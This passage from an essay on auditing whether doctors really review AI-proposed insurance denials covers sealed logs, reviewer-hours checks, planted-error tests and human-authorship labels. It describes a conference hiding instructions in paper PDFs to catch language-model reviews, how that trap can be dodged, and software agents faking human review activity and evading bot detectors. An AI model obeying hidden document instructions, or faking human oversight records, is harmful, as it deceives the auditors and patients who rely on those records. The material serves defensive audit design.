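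People who understand both medicine and how AI systems fail are the scarcer resource. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 auditors produced New York's published reports, and that the three busiest produced more than half of them. If a pool contains only three firms, an insurer can build ties with all three, and random assignment will offer little protection. A regulator with so few auditors to choose from could start with a few audits and train people from outside the industry. For the extra inspections in Gujarat, the researchers hired engineers and scientists who had recently retired from the regulator there.

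## Records that show what a person did

An auditor usually arrives months after the insurer's doctors have finished their reviews, so she has to work from records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing AI agents, gives a useful list of what to record about a human decision: who made it and with what authority, what information they saw, what they decided and when, and what they changed. The insurer's software could log most of this automatically, but the auditor would still have to work out how much each entry proves.

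### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it proves | What it merely suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Somebody, or some program, used the doctor's login | The doctor was at work | Colleagues share a password |
| What the screen showed | The system displayed page 40 of the file | The doctor read page 40 | An open page can go unread |
| Time per case | The longest the doctor can have spent on the file on that screen | A long time means careful reading | The doctor left the file open over lunch |
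| Edits | The letter differs from the AI's draft | Somebody thought about the case | New wording can leave the decision untouched |
| Written reasons | Somebody entered a reason | The doctor weighed the evidence | The reason is a stock phrase, or AI wrote it |
| Overrulings | The final decision differs from the AI's proposal | The doctor used independent judgement | The AI is poor, or the doctor reverses cases at random |

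Every row holds only if nobody has altered the log. Even then, most of these records are better for disproving a claim than for supporting it. If a file was open for 22.5 seconds, the doctor did not spend six minutes reading it on that screen, which is why Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds was such damaging evidence.

A list of the pages a doctor opened can reveal more than the total time spent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which some draft briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the error in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and they had looked at no such line in any of the 16 reviews that let an error through. The numbers are small, and checking a figure is verification rather than judgment. A doctor who has to judge medical necessity can open the right page and still decide badly. But if the specialist's letter is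 on page 40 and nobody opened that page, the auditor has found a failed review.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that software mark whether a person reworded the AI's draft or replaced it with a different decision, because the two can look identical in a log. For example, a doctor who only softened the tone of 5,000 AI-drafted denial letters would have 5,000 edits on record, even though every patient was still denied.

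Records of how often people overrule an AI are the easiest to misread. Suppose one insurer's AI is wrong in 20 of every 100 proposed denials, and its doctors catch 5 of those errors. Another insurer's AI is wrong in 5 of every 100, and its doctors catch 4. The first insurer's doctors overrule the AI more often, but they miss three quarters of its errors, while the second insurer's doctors miss a fifth. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing the overruling rate with the AI's measured error rate. An insurer could measure that error rate by having independent doctors reread a random sample of files.

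A doctor who never overrules the AI may still be reviewing properly if she has seen few files. If the system is wrong on 5 percent of files, a batch of 40 has a 13 percent chance of containing no errors.

The records also have to cover the cases that no doctor saw. An insurer might claim that a doctor reviews every denial the AI marks as uncertain. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight setups that were about equally accurate. A rule that sent every answer scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9 percent of the answers under one setup and 41 percent under another. At those rates, the same written policy would send doctors either 900 or 41,000 of 100,000 denials, depending on the setup.

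Some questions can't be answered from a list of events alone. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of whether a human was able to intervene. An entry showing that a doctor approved a denial at 10:14 isn't enough to establish that. The auditor also needs to know whether the doctor had the authority to order payment then, and when the denial letter went out. If the system sent the letter at 10:13, the denial had already been decided when the doctor approved it.

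### The reviewer-hours check

An auditor can compare the number of reviews an insurer claims with the time its doctors had to do them. This test is useful because it requires no information about individual cases. Organic inspectors make a similar check when they compare a farm's sales with its acreage.

At six minutes each, 100,000 reviews take 10,000 hours. Suppose the insurer has two doctors, and each has 1,500 hours a year for reviews after leave, training and other duties. Together they have 3,000 hours, so they could have given at most 30 percent of the cases a full six-minute review.

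Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same comparison as a formula. If *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the time reviewers have, real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

When reviewers don't have enough time, *C* / (*V* × *L*) is the share of the work they could have covered. Here it is 3,000 / 10,000, or 0.3. Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can use AI to submit more material, but the same calculation applies to an insurer.

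Overloaded reviewers may hurry through every case instead of skipping some. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they could spend on each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. If the insurer's two doctors spread their time evenly, each denial would get 1.8 minutes.

The insurer's doctors could cover every case only if they averaged 1.8 minutes or less per case. Many cases may be simple enough to need less than six minutes, but then the insurer has to advertise a lower average. If the doctors covered more than 30 percent of cases by reviewing the quick ones, they left out the difficult ones, where patients most needed a doctor's review.

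The check can expose an impossible claim, but it can't confirm that anyone did the review. Seven doctors would have 10,500 hours, which is enough, but they could still approve every denial without reviewing it.

The result also depends on where the figure for hours comes from. One employee with access to the insurer's database could add 7,000 hours of imaginary reviews in an afternoon. Payroll records are harder to fake because other people hold matching records and have reasons to object. The bank has a record of what the insurer paid, the tax office expects tax on the wages, and a doctor will notice a tax bill for wages she never received. If the insurer contracts with an outside firm of reviewers, both companies keep records of the contract, and their invoices and payments should match.

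The insurer could make the payroll look right by paying for the missing 7,000 hours, but at $80 an hour this would cost $560,000, which is all the money it saved by employing too few doctors. Payroll records would still show only whom the insurer paid, not what they did, so the auditor should subtract the time doctors spend on appeals and other work, and ask the doctors whether her figures are right.

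### How to seal a record

Payroll reveals nothing about a particular patient's case. For that the auditor needs the review log, and some assurance that nobody has rewritten it. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, begin with the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, and scientists leave none blank, so it is hard to insert or remove an entry without leaving signs. A digital file has no such protection, but software can supply it. For the insurer, it could work like this:

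1. When a doctor decides a case, the software computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that anyone with the record can recompute, but that nobody can turn back into the record. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
2. The doctor signs the hash with a secret digital key, which ties the record to whoever holds the key.
3. An outside service adds the date and time and signs the result. It receives only the hash, so it never sees the patient's file.
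4. The software puts each record's hash into the next record, which forms a chain. If somebody later changes record 500, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 501. Hiding the change means altering record 501 as well, then 502, and so on to the end.
5. The insurer regularly gives the latest hash to somebody it doesn't control. A forger inside the company could rebuild the whole chain, but the new chain wouldn't match the outside copy.

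The company Surety has run a chain of this kind since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). Nobody can alter the printed copies later. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, combines a chain with outside time stamps so that an auditor can check the log without trusting the company that runs it.

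The outside copy also protects the end of the chain. The chained log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a system that limits what AI assistants can see on a shared screen, has a known gap. If somebody deletes the last entries, the remaining ones still match. An insurer that deposited a hash once a year could therefore delete months of recent records undetected before the next deposit. If it deposited a hash every hour, along with the number of records so far, it could delete at most an hour of records undetected.

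None of these steps can show that an entry was true when someone made it. If a doctor approves a denial without reading it and the log states that she considered the whole file, the software will hash, sign, stamp and chain the false entry as it would a true one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), which proposes sealed records of AI agents' actions and human approvals, adds that a compromised system could suppress the real record and seal a harmless substitute. The ore scheme in Congo had the same weakness, because someone could put a genuine tag on a bag from the wrong mine.

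A company can also leave records out. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard for public registers of signed statements, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of what they sign. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt from a trusted register. Every denial letter could carry such a receipt. A patient whose letter had none would know something was wrong, and an auditor could compare the numbers of letters and receipts.

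The time stamp has to come before the letter. As Haber and Stornetta point out, a stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated a document. If the insurer refused patients in March but wrote all its reasons in December, accurate December stamps would not show that it had those reasons when it refused them.

These limits also matter legally. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and Article 14 separately requires human oversight. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that logging can support oversight but doesn't by itself satisfy that requirement.

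### Proving that a person fired

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed an early and unusually detailed design for sealed records of human decisions. They wanted to check after each attack whether a human had ordered it, because inspectors can't easily tell a remotely controlled drone from one that selects its own targets. The two may be the same machine with different software, and armed forces would refuse to let inspectors read the software and could replace it the next day.

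In their design, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record. The operator and the commander are each responsible for a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon won't work without the keys. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores only the time of the attack command and a hash of the record. The station then sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which records when the weapon fires. If the command came from the station, its time stamp must be earlier than the time of firing.

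Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics. Later they can ask for the original record of an attack and check it against its code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests waiting until the information no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months. The organisation could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. Warning signs would include a reaction too fast for a human and, as in the reviewer-hours check, a swarm of weapons that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators.

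Gubrud and Altmann concede that it "is difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command. Their evidence trail makes forgery harder, but a video of the operator's hands can't show whether the operator examined the target or accepted whatever the computer highlighted. Altmann also says that the design still needs testing and that the ways states might cheat need systematic study.

The second recorder is the most useful part of the design for an insurer. The firm that prints and posts the denial letters could keep its own sealed record of when each one arrived for printing. If letters arrived before doctors approved them, comparing the two sets of records would reveal it, and the insurer would need the printing firm's collusion to hide it.

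### When software can do the clicking

Checks on grain rely on a physical limit, the amount an acre can yield. Records of office work used to rely on one too, because only a person could open a file, scroll through it and type a reason. Software agents can now do all three, so a record of these actions no longer shows by itself that a person did them.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven AI agents booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts. The agents used real browsers and completed every task, typically within three minutes. An agent with access to an insurer's system could likewise open each denial, page through the file, wait six minutes and enter a plausible reason. If the insurer also paid a doctor for those hours, the log and the payroll would both look as if the doctor had reviewed the files.

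The doctor may be the one cheating, rather than the insurer. The insurer could write false log entries without an agent's help, but a doctor who works from home and earns a fee for each review could leave an agent running and go out. The insurer would then be making a false claim in good faith.

Wang and colleagues could distinguish all seven agents from 56 students by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some agents pasted in whole passages, and some jumped to a button without moving the cursor across the screen. A commercial detection service detected only one of the seven. But Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. Even when a doctor is moving the mouse, the doctor may not be reading.

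Companies that run online surveys have the same problem, and researchers disagree about how bad it is. Political scientist Sean Westwood found that AI agents could complete surveys while evading nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). By contrast, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a test by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, in which its checker flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific, and the test used five known agents, so the result is weak evidence of how the checker would perform against an agent built to beat it.

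An identity check shows who opened an account or started a session, not who did the work afterwards. Prolific advertises participants who are "100% human, ID-checked". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, but the identity check couldn't rule out AI use. The insurer could ask for a fingerprint at random moments during the day, which would at least require the doctor to stay nearby.

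Supervising the work gives stronger evidence. Doctors could spend a few randomly chosen days working in a supervised room, on computers that can't run outside software. The auditor would know that people did those reviews, and could compare how fast the doctors worked and how often they overruled the AI with their records for the rest of the year. Doctors will probably be more careful when watched, so a large difference would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove fraud.

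Interviews can test whether a person took in the information. An auditor could choose a case that a doctor decided that morning and ask her, in private and without the log, what the difficult point was. The auditor would have to ask soon, because a doctor who reads ten files an hour will forget most of them within days. One blank answer means little, but if a doctor can't recall anything about a dozen recent cases, the auditor should doubt that she read the files.

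### Watching the doctors

Logging every page, keystroke and pause means watching doctors all day. A doctor could reasonably object that the insurer, not she, made the claim about human review, and that her employer could use the same data to rank her against colleagues and cut her time per file. The monitoring might even make reviews worse, if doctors started to focus on their recorded times instead of reading. Filming a person's hands may be proportionate when she can fire a missile, but it is hard to justify when she is deciding whether to refuse payment for a blood test.

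Much of the evidence doesn't require such close monitoring. The reviewer-hours check uses only total denials and total hours, and the insurer can report overrulings for a whole department. Totals can hide one doctor who approves everything, so an auditor may sometimes need to look at individuals. She can wait until she has a reason to do so.

Sampling reduces the intrusion further. The software could keep a basic record of every case (who decided, when and why) and a detailed record of a random 2 percent, without telling the doctors which. The auditor would still get 2,000 detailed records a year, but a patient who challenges one of the other 98,000 denials would find only the basic record.

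Who holds the data also matters. PerceptFence logs decisions without the text on the screen, and Mandato can replace sensitive details with hashes. These measures keep patients' information from outsiders, but they don't protect the doctor from her employer, who still has the originals. Gubrud and Altmann's design leaves the full record with the state and gives outsiders only codes. A doctor instead needs an independent custodian to hold the detailed records, with the insurer receiving only totals. The software could encrypt each detailed record so that only the custodian could open it.

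Some doctors may come to want these records. If a manager demands 160 reviews an hour and later blames a doctor for signing a wrongful denial, a log that the manager can't alter may be the doctor's best evidence that she didn't have time to read the file.

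## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A doctor who leaves each file open for six minutes without reading it can produce the same records as one who reads every page. Their decisions differ only when the AI system is wrong, and an auditor usually doesn't know when that is. She can plant known errors by preparing some wrong denials herself and mixing them in with the real ones. A doctor who signs all the planted denials is probably not checking the files.

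### Ann, Bob and the till

The economist David Rahman set out the theory behind such tests in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). The article's 2010 draft opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Ann is too busy to check. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch he reports, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

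In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

An auditor could pay a doctor on the same principle. Suppose the doctor reviews 100 proposed denials, 5 with a planted error and 95 known to be correct. Rahman's formula gives her $160 for each error she catches and $8.42 for each correct denial she upholds. She earns about $800 if she signs everything, and the same if she overturns everything. Reading every file earns her $1,600 but takes ten hours, which are worth $800 at her usual rate, so all three options leave her equally well off. If both payments were higher, reading would be the better choice. The 95 correct denials are essential because a doctor who overturned every case would get full marks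 on a test containing only errors.

The test fails if somebody tells Bob which nights Ann took the money. An insurer's managers would have a motive to tip off their doctors, so the auditor has to hide the list of planted errors from the managers too.

Rahman points out that organisations already use similar tests. Undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office have tried to get Medicare billing numbers without the proper documents, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the tasks. The ICO's *Human review* toolkit for organisations that use AI suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

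### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system shows at once whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the system removes it and she examines the bag again. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fakes must take extra training.

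In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these fakes, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system put a fake in 2.9 percent of bags. The study also used nearly 1,200 of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes were more likely to catch the real items. Overall, though, screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for the fakes. A certifier could therefore use planted errors to compare doctors, but should expect the scores to overstate how many real errors the doctors catch.

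One reason is that fakes can be too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images. Their ratings indicated that 34 percent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65 percent of the images of loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of the images of a bag.

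Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the fakes. As more screeners approached full marks, the scores became less useful for telling good screeners from bad ones.

AI-written errors can have similar flaws. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers. Human raters checked 50 of these contradictions and found that 34 percent didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. AI review systems performed poorly on the planted contradictions and even worse on real mistakes.

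### How people do when the AI is wrong

Researchers have also planted errors in AI advice to doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

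Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

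Neither study involved insurance claims, and errors were far more common in both than they would be at a decent insurer. Still, the studies suggest that a certifier who required doctors to catch 95 percent of planted errors would fail many who had actually read the files. The certifier could set a fairer pass mark by first running a trial in which doctors work through the same test files under supervision.

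Asking reviewers how carefully they checked is little help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Many had run checks, but these were too generic to expose the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that catching one error keeps people alert only briefly.

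### How to plant a wrong denial

For the insurer, a test could work as follows.

1. The auditor collects mistakes that the AI system has really made, from successful appeals and from files that independent doctors have reread. She builds test files from closed cases, with new names and dates.
2. She adds some correct denials made in the same way, so that a doctor can't pass by overturning every file that looks like a test.
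3. She deposits a sealed copy of the list with an outsider, so that nobody can later change which files counted as tests. Doctors know that tests happen, but neither they nor their managers know which files are involved.
4. The files enter the ordinary queue at random times throughout the year.
5. Once a doctor has decided, software that the auditor controls withdraws the file before anyone prints a letter.
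6. The auditor scores the decisions and later tells the doctors what they missed.

Using closed cases protects patients if the fifth step fails, because the letter would refuse treatment to somebody who doesn't exist. The auditor could instead take a live claim that the system was going to pay and mark it for denial. That would be more realistic, but a real patient would wait longer for the money, and a mistake with the software could leave her without it.

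The insurer's technical staff will probably have to help, since a doctor may look up an invented patient in another database and find no record. The few employees who help will know which files are tests, so they shouldn't report to the manager whose doctors the auditor is testing.

Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a proposed denial that ignores a specialist's letter on page 40 of the file. The letter has to stay in the file, because it would be unfair to fail a doctor for overlooking evidence that the auditor had deleted.

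The severity of the errors a reviewer catches matters as much as the total. Suppose an auditor plants 50 minor errors, such as a citation of the wrong policy clause, and 10 serious ones that would deny someone urgent treatment. One doctor catches every minor error and one of the serious ones. Another catches 41 minor errors and all 10 serious ones. Both have caught 51 of 60, but the first has missed nine errors that would deny someone urgent treatment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends a similar breakdown for companies that use AI in research. For each level of severity, they would report how many AI outputs had defects and how long the defects took to find.

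### What 51 out of 60 means

Catching 51 of 60 planted errors is a score of 85 percent, but luck plays a part in any sample of this size. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true catch rates are reasonably consistent with the result. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of planted errors and *z* as 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

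For 51 out of 60, this gives a range of about 74 to 92 percent. A doctor who normally catches 85 percent of errors but skips one file in ten would catch 76.5 percent, which is inside the range. A test with 60 planted errors therefore can't reliably detect a doctor who occasionally skips files. If a doctor catches 340 out of 400, the score is still 85 percent, but the range narrows to 81 to 88 percent.

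A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If a doctor misses one error in 20, her chance of catching 60 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 percent. A score of 60 out of 60 is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5 percent. Ten out of 10 on the serious errors is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 26 percent, so the auditor should plant more serious errors than a typical batch of denials would contain.

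Complete rubber-stamping is much easier to catch. A doctor who detects 85 percent of errors has about one chance in 13,000 of missing five in a row. A handful of tests is therefore enough for an auditor to find out whether a doctor reads the files at all, provided the planted errors aren't unusually hard to spot.

Ranking doctors against one another takes far more planted errors. Buser and colleagues calculated how many fake threats each screener had to see before differences between screeners' scores mostly reflected skill rather than luck. About 100 were enough for rough comparisons while the fakes were still challenging. The recommended standard is stricter when a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and meeting it took an average of 214 fakes per screener. An insurer that disciplined doctors for bad scores on 20 planted errors would often punish doctors who had only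 been unlucky.

### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. Psychologists have found the same pattern in radiology and baggage screening.

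Part of the effect may be reasonable, since the rarer errors are, the more files a doctor has to read to find one. *Counting the Bandages* tested this logic on an AI reviewer. Under its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as ten hours lost, so checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. When the reviewer was told the rate was 2 percent, it checked nothing in three runs out of four. People may not calculate this precisely, but a doctor who hasn't seen a wrong denial for weeks has little reason to expect one in the next file.

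Planting more errors can counteract this. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the images that needed labels were cancerous, and the platform mixed in others with known answers to give feedback. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the known images were cancerous than when a fifth were. Reviewers who are more ready to find errors will probably also see some that aren't there, so the insurer should expect to pay a few claims unnecessarily.

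The right number of planted errors therefore depends on how accurate the AI system is. If it is wrong 5 times in 100, doctors already see plenty of mistakes, and a few hundred planted ones a year are enough to measure how many they catch. If it is wrong once in 1,000, only about 100 of the insurer's 100,000 denials are real errors. To raise the share of wrong denials to the airport's level of roughly 3 in 100, the auditor would have to plant about 3,000. Reviewing them would take 300 hours and cost $24,000, or 3 percent of the cost of genuine review.

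She would have to keep planting errors all year. If she planted 3,000 in March and none afterwards, the March score would come from doctors who were seeing many more errors than in any other month.

### Two other tests

In a blind second review, another doctor decides the same case without seeing the first doctor's decision or the AI system's proposal. This test needs no invented patients, and its errors are real ones made by the AI system. Gujarat's back-checks worked similarly. Duflo and colleagues explain that the back-checks were a good substitute for Rahman's secret changes because pollution already varied at random, so an auditor who hadn't measured it couldn't guess the right answer.

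Planted errors become more useful as AI improves, because real errors become rarer. If the system is wrong 5 times in 100, a sample of 1,000 proposed denials will contain about 50 real errors, nearly as many as in the 60-error test. But if it is wrong once in 1,000, the sample will contain about one, and the auditor will learn almost nothing about whether doctors catch errors.

Second reviewers also make mistakes, often the same ones as the first. In the white-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues combined seven students' judgements by majority vote. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the majority missed more of them than the average student did, because voting increases errors when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The insurer should therefore send every disagreement to a senior panel instead of settling it by majority vote.

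Another test is to show doctors some files without the AI system's suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level they reached without advice. An auditor could look for the same effect among the insurer's doctors. Suppose they correctly approve payment in 54 of 60 difficult files without a suggestion, but in only 36 of 60 similar files when the system wrongly proposes denial. The doctors evidently know enough medicine and are deferring to the system. If they had approved only 36 in both groups, the remedy would be training or more specialised doctors.

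This test is better at measuring whether doctors can judge a case themselves than whether they usually do. A doctor can see at once that a file has no suggestion for her to approve. She may read those files carefully and still sign all the others unread, so the auditor needs planted errors as well.

### When software catches the errors

None of these tests can prove that a person did the checking. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but the systems together caught 93. If AI models did as well with denials, an insurer could run every file through several of them, have a doctor click whatever they recommended, and score higher than doctors who read each page and caught 85 percent. The known correct denials might expose such an insurer, but only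 if the models raised more false alarms than honest doctors do, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions may not help an auditor tell people from software, because Litvak didn't test whether people would notice them, and the next generation of models might.

An insurer that used software to pass a planted-error test would still be lying if it said a doctor had reviewed each denial. An auditor can detect that lie only by planting something that software and people respond to differently.

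The organisers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, tested their peer reviewers this way. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that some reviewers worked under a rule that allowed limited use of language models, and others under a rule that banned it. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to accept the ban. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

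The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would read it but a person normally wouldn't see it. It told the model to include two particular phrases in the review. Software picked each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

The test caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers. It also removed 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

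The safeguards against false accusations were strong. The organisers didn't rely on general AI-text detectors, and they punished only people who had accepted the ban. A person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001.

Guilty reviewers had a much better chance of escaping detection. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 percent of the time in the organisers' trials, but a reviewer could delete the instruction, or read the model's review and then write her own. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. The 1 percent is therefore a minimum, made up mostly of people who pasted in a paper and copied out the answer. Having another model paraphrase the review may not remove the mark, though. *Detecting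 LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), the research by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah behind the ICML test, found that more than 94 percent of marked reviews kept their mark after a second model reworded them.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026 and drew complaints, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". He had found hidden text in a paper and at first rejected it because he thought its authors were trying to cheat. He withdrew the rejection when he saw similar text in a second paper, but a less curious reviewer might not have corrected the mistake. Some of the phrases NeurIPS asked for, such as "The claims of the paper", are ones a person could easily write, so one of them alone is much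 weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML test, said researchers there had given it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from AI.

The insurer's auditor could hide a similar instruction in her test files, asking any language model to put two unusual words in the written reason for the decision. That would catch a doctor who pastes files into a chatbot and copies the reply, but not one who reads the chatbot's answer and types a reason herself. It would also stop working once doctors learned to look for hidden text. Planted errors still work when doctors know about them, because a doctor has to read every denial to find the fake ones.

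## Certifying that a work was made by a human

An auditor can test a doctor's review of denials by planting a wrong one in the files, but a certifier can't test a novelist this way. Most novelists have finished the book before anyone asks how they wrote it. The certifier therefore has to rely on the author's word, the text itself and any surviving records of the writing. Current labels differ mainly in which of these they use.

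### Six labels

The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark now has two sister schemes. The Society of Authors launched one in Britain in March 2026, and within six months more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books (Dillon, *Human Authored*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada opened another to its almost 3,000 members in November (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026). In each scheme, authors sign a declaration that they wrote the text themselves.

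According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild verifies authors' identities, limits how many new titles each can register in a year, charges non-members $10 a title and keeps a public database of registered books. These precautions would hinder someone trying to certify hundreds of machine-written books under invented names, but not an author who uses their real name and lies about a single book.

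Eighteen German-language children's publishers presented their own label at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2026 to tell parents that people wrote, designed and checked a book. Hesse (2026) reports in *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein* that the publishers apparently plan no independent checks. VerifiedHuman, which also covers musicians, artists and voice actors, asks its members to commit to a standard for their field but doesn't scan their work. It compares itself to Fair Trade coffee, although fair-trade auditors can ask to see invoices.

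The other two labels involve some examination. Books by People, the start-up that looks at manuscripts' revision histories, calls its assessment a "short review". Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, uses a system called MadeByHumans, which runs detection programs, including Pangram and Identifai, on articles and images before publication. If the programs find signs of AI, an editor has to review the material before overriding the warning.

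| Label | Permitted uses of AI | Who decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Spelling and grammar correction, and very general brainstorming | The author | Her own knowledge |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Anything that doesn't generate text, including outlining | The author | Her own knowledge |
| German children's publishers | Research, analysis and internal work | The publisher | Its dealings with authors and illustrators |
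| VerifiedHuman | Depends on a five-level scale of AI assistance | The creator | Her own knowledge |
| Books by People | Whatever its own standards allow | The certifier | Manuscript history, the author's account and text analysis |
| MadeByHumans | AI help, which earns a different badge if disclosed | The news outlet's editors | Detectors and editorial checks |

Press Gazette thinks it is the first news outlet to obtain independent verification that its work is human-made, but it owns half of the joint venture that runs MadeByHumans, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*. (That article carries a notice that AI drafted it and people edited it, so it would not qualify as human-made.) The system records which checks took place. An outside auditor could use that record to count how often editors override warnings and ask what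 they did before overriding them, but Press Gazette mentions no such audit in its announcement.

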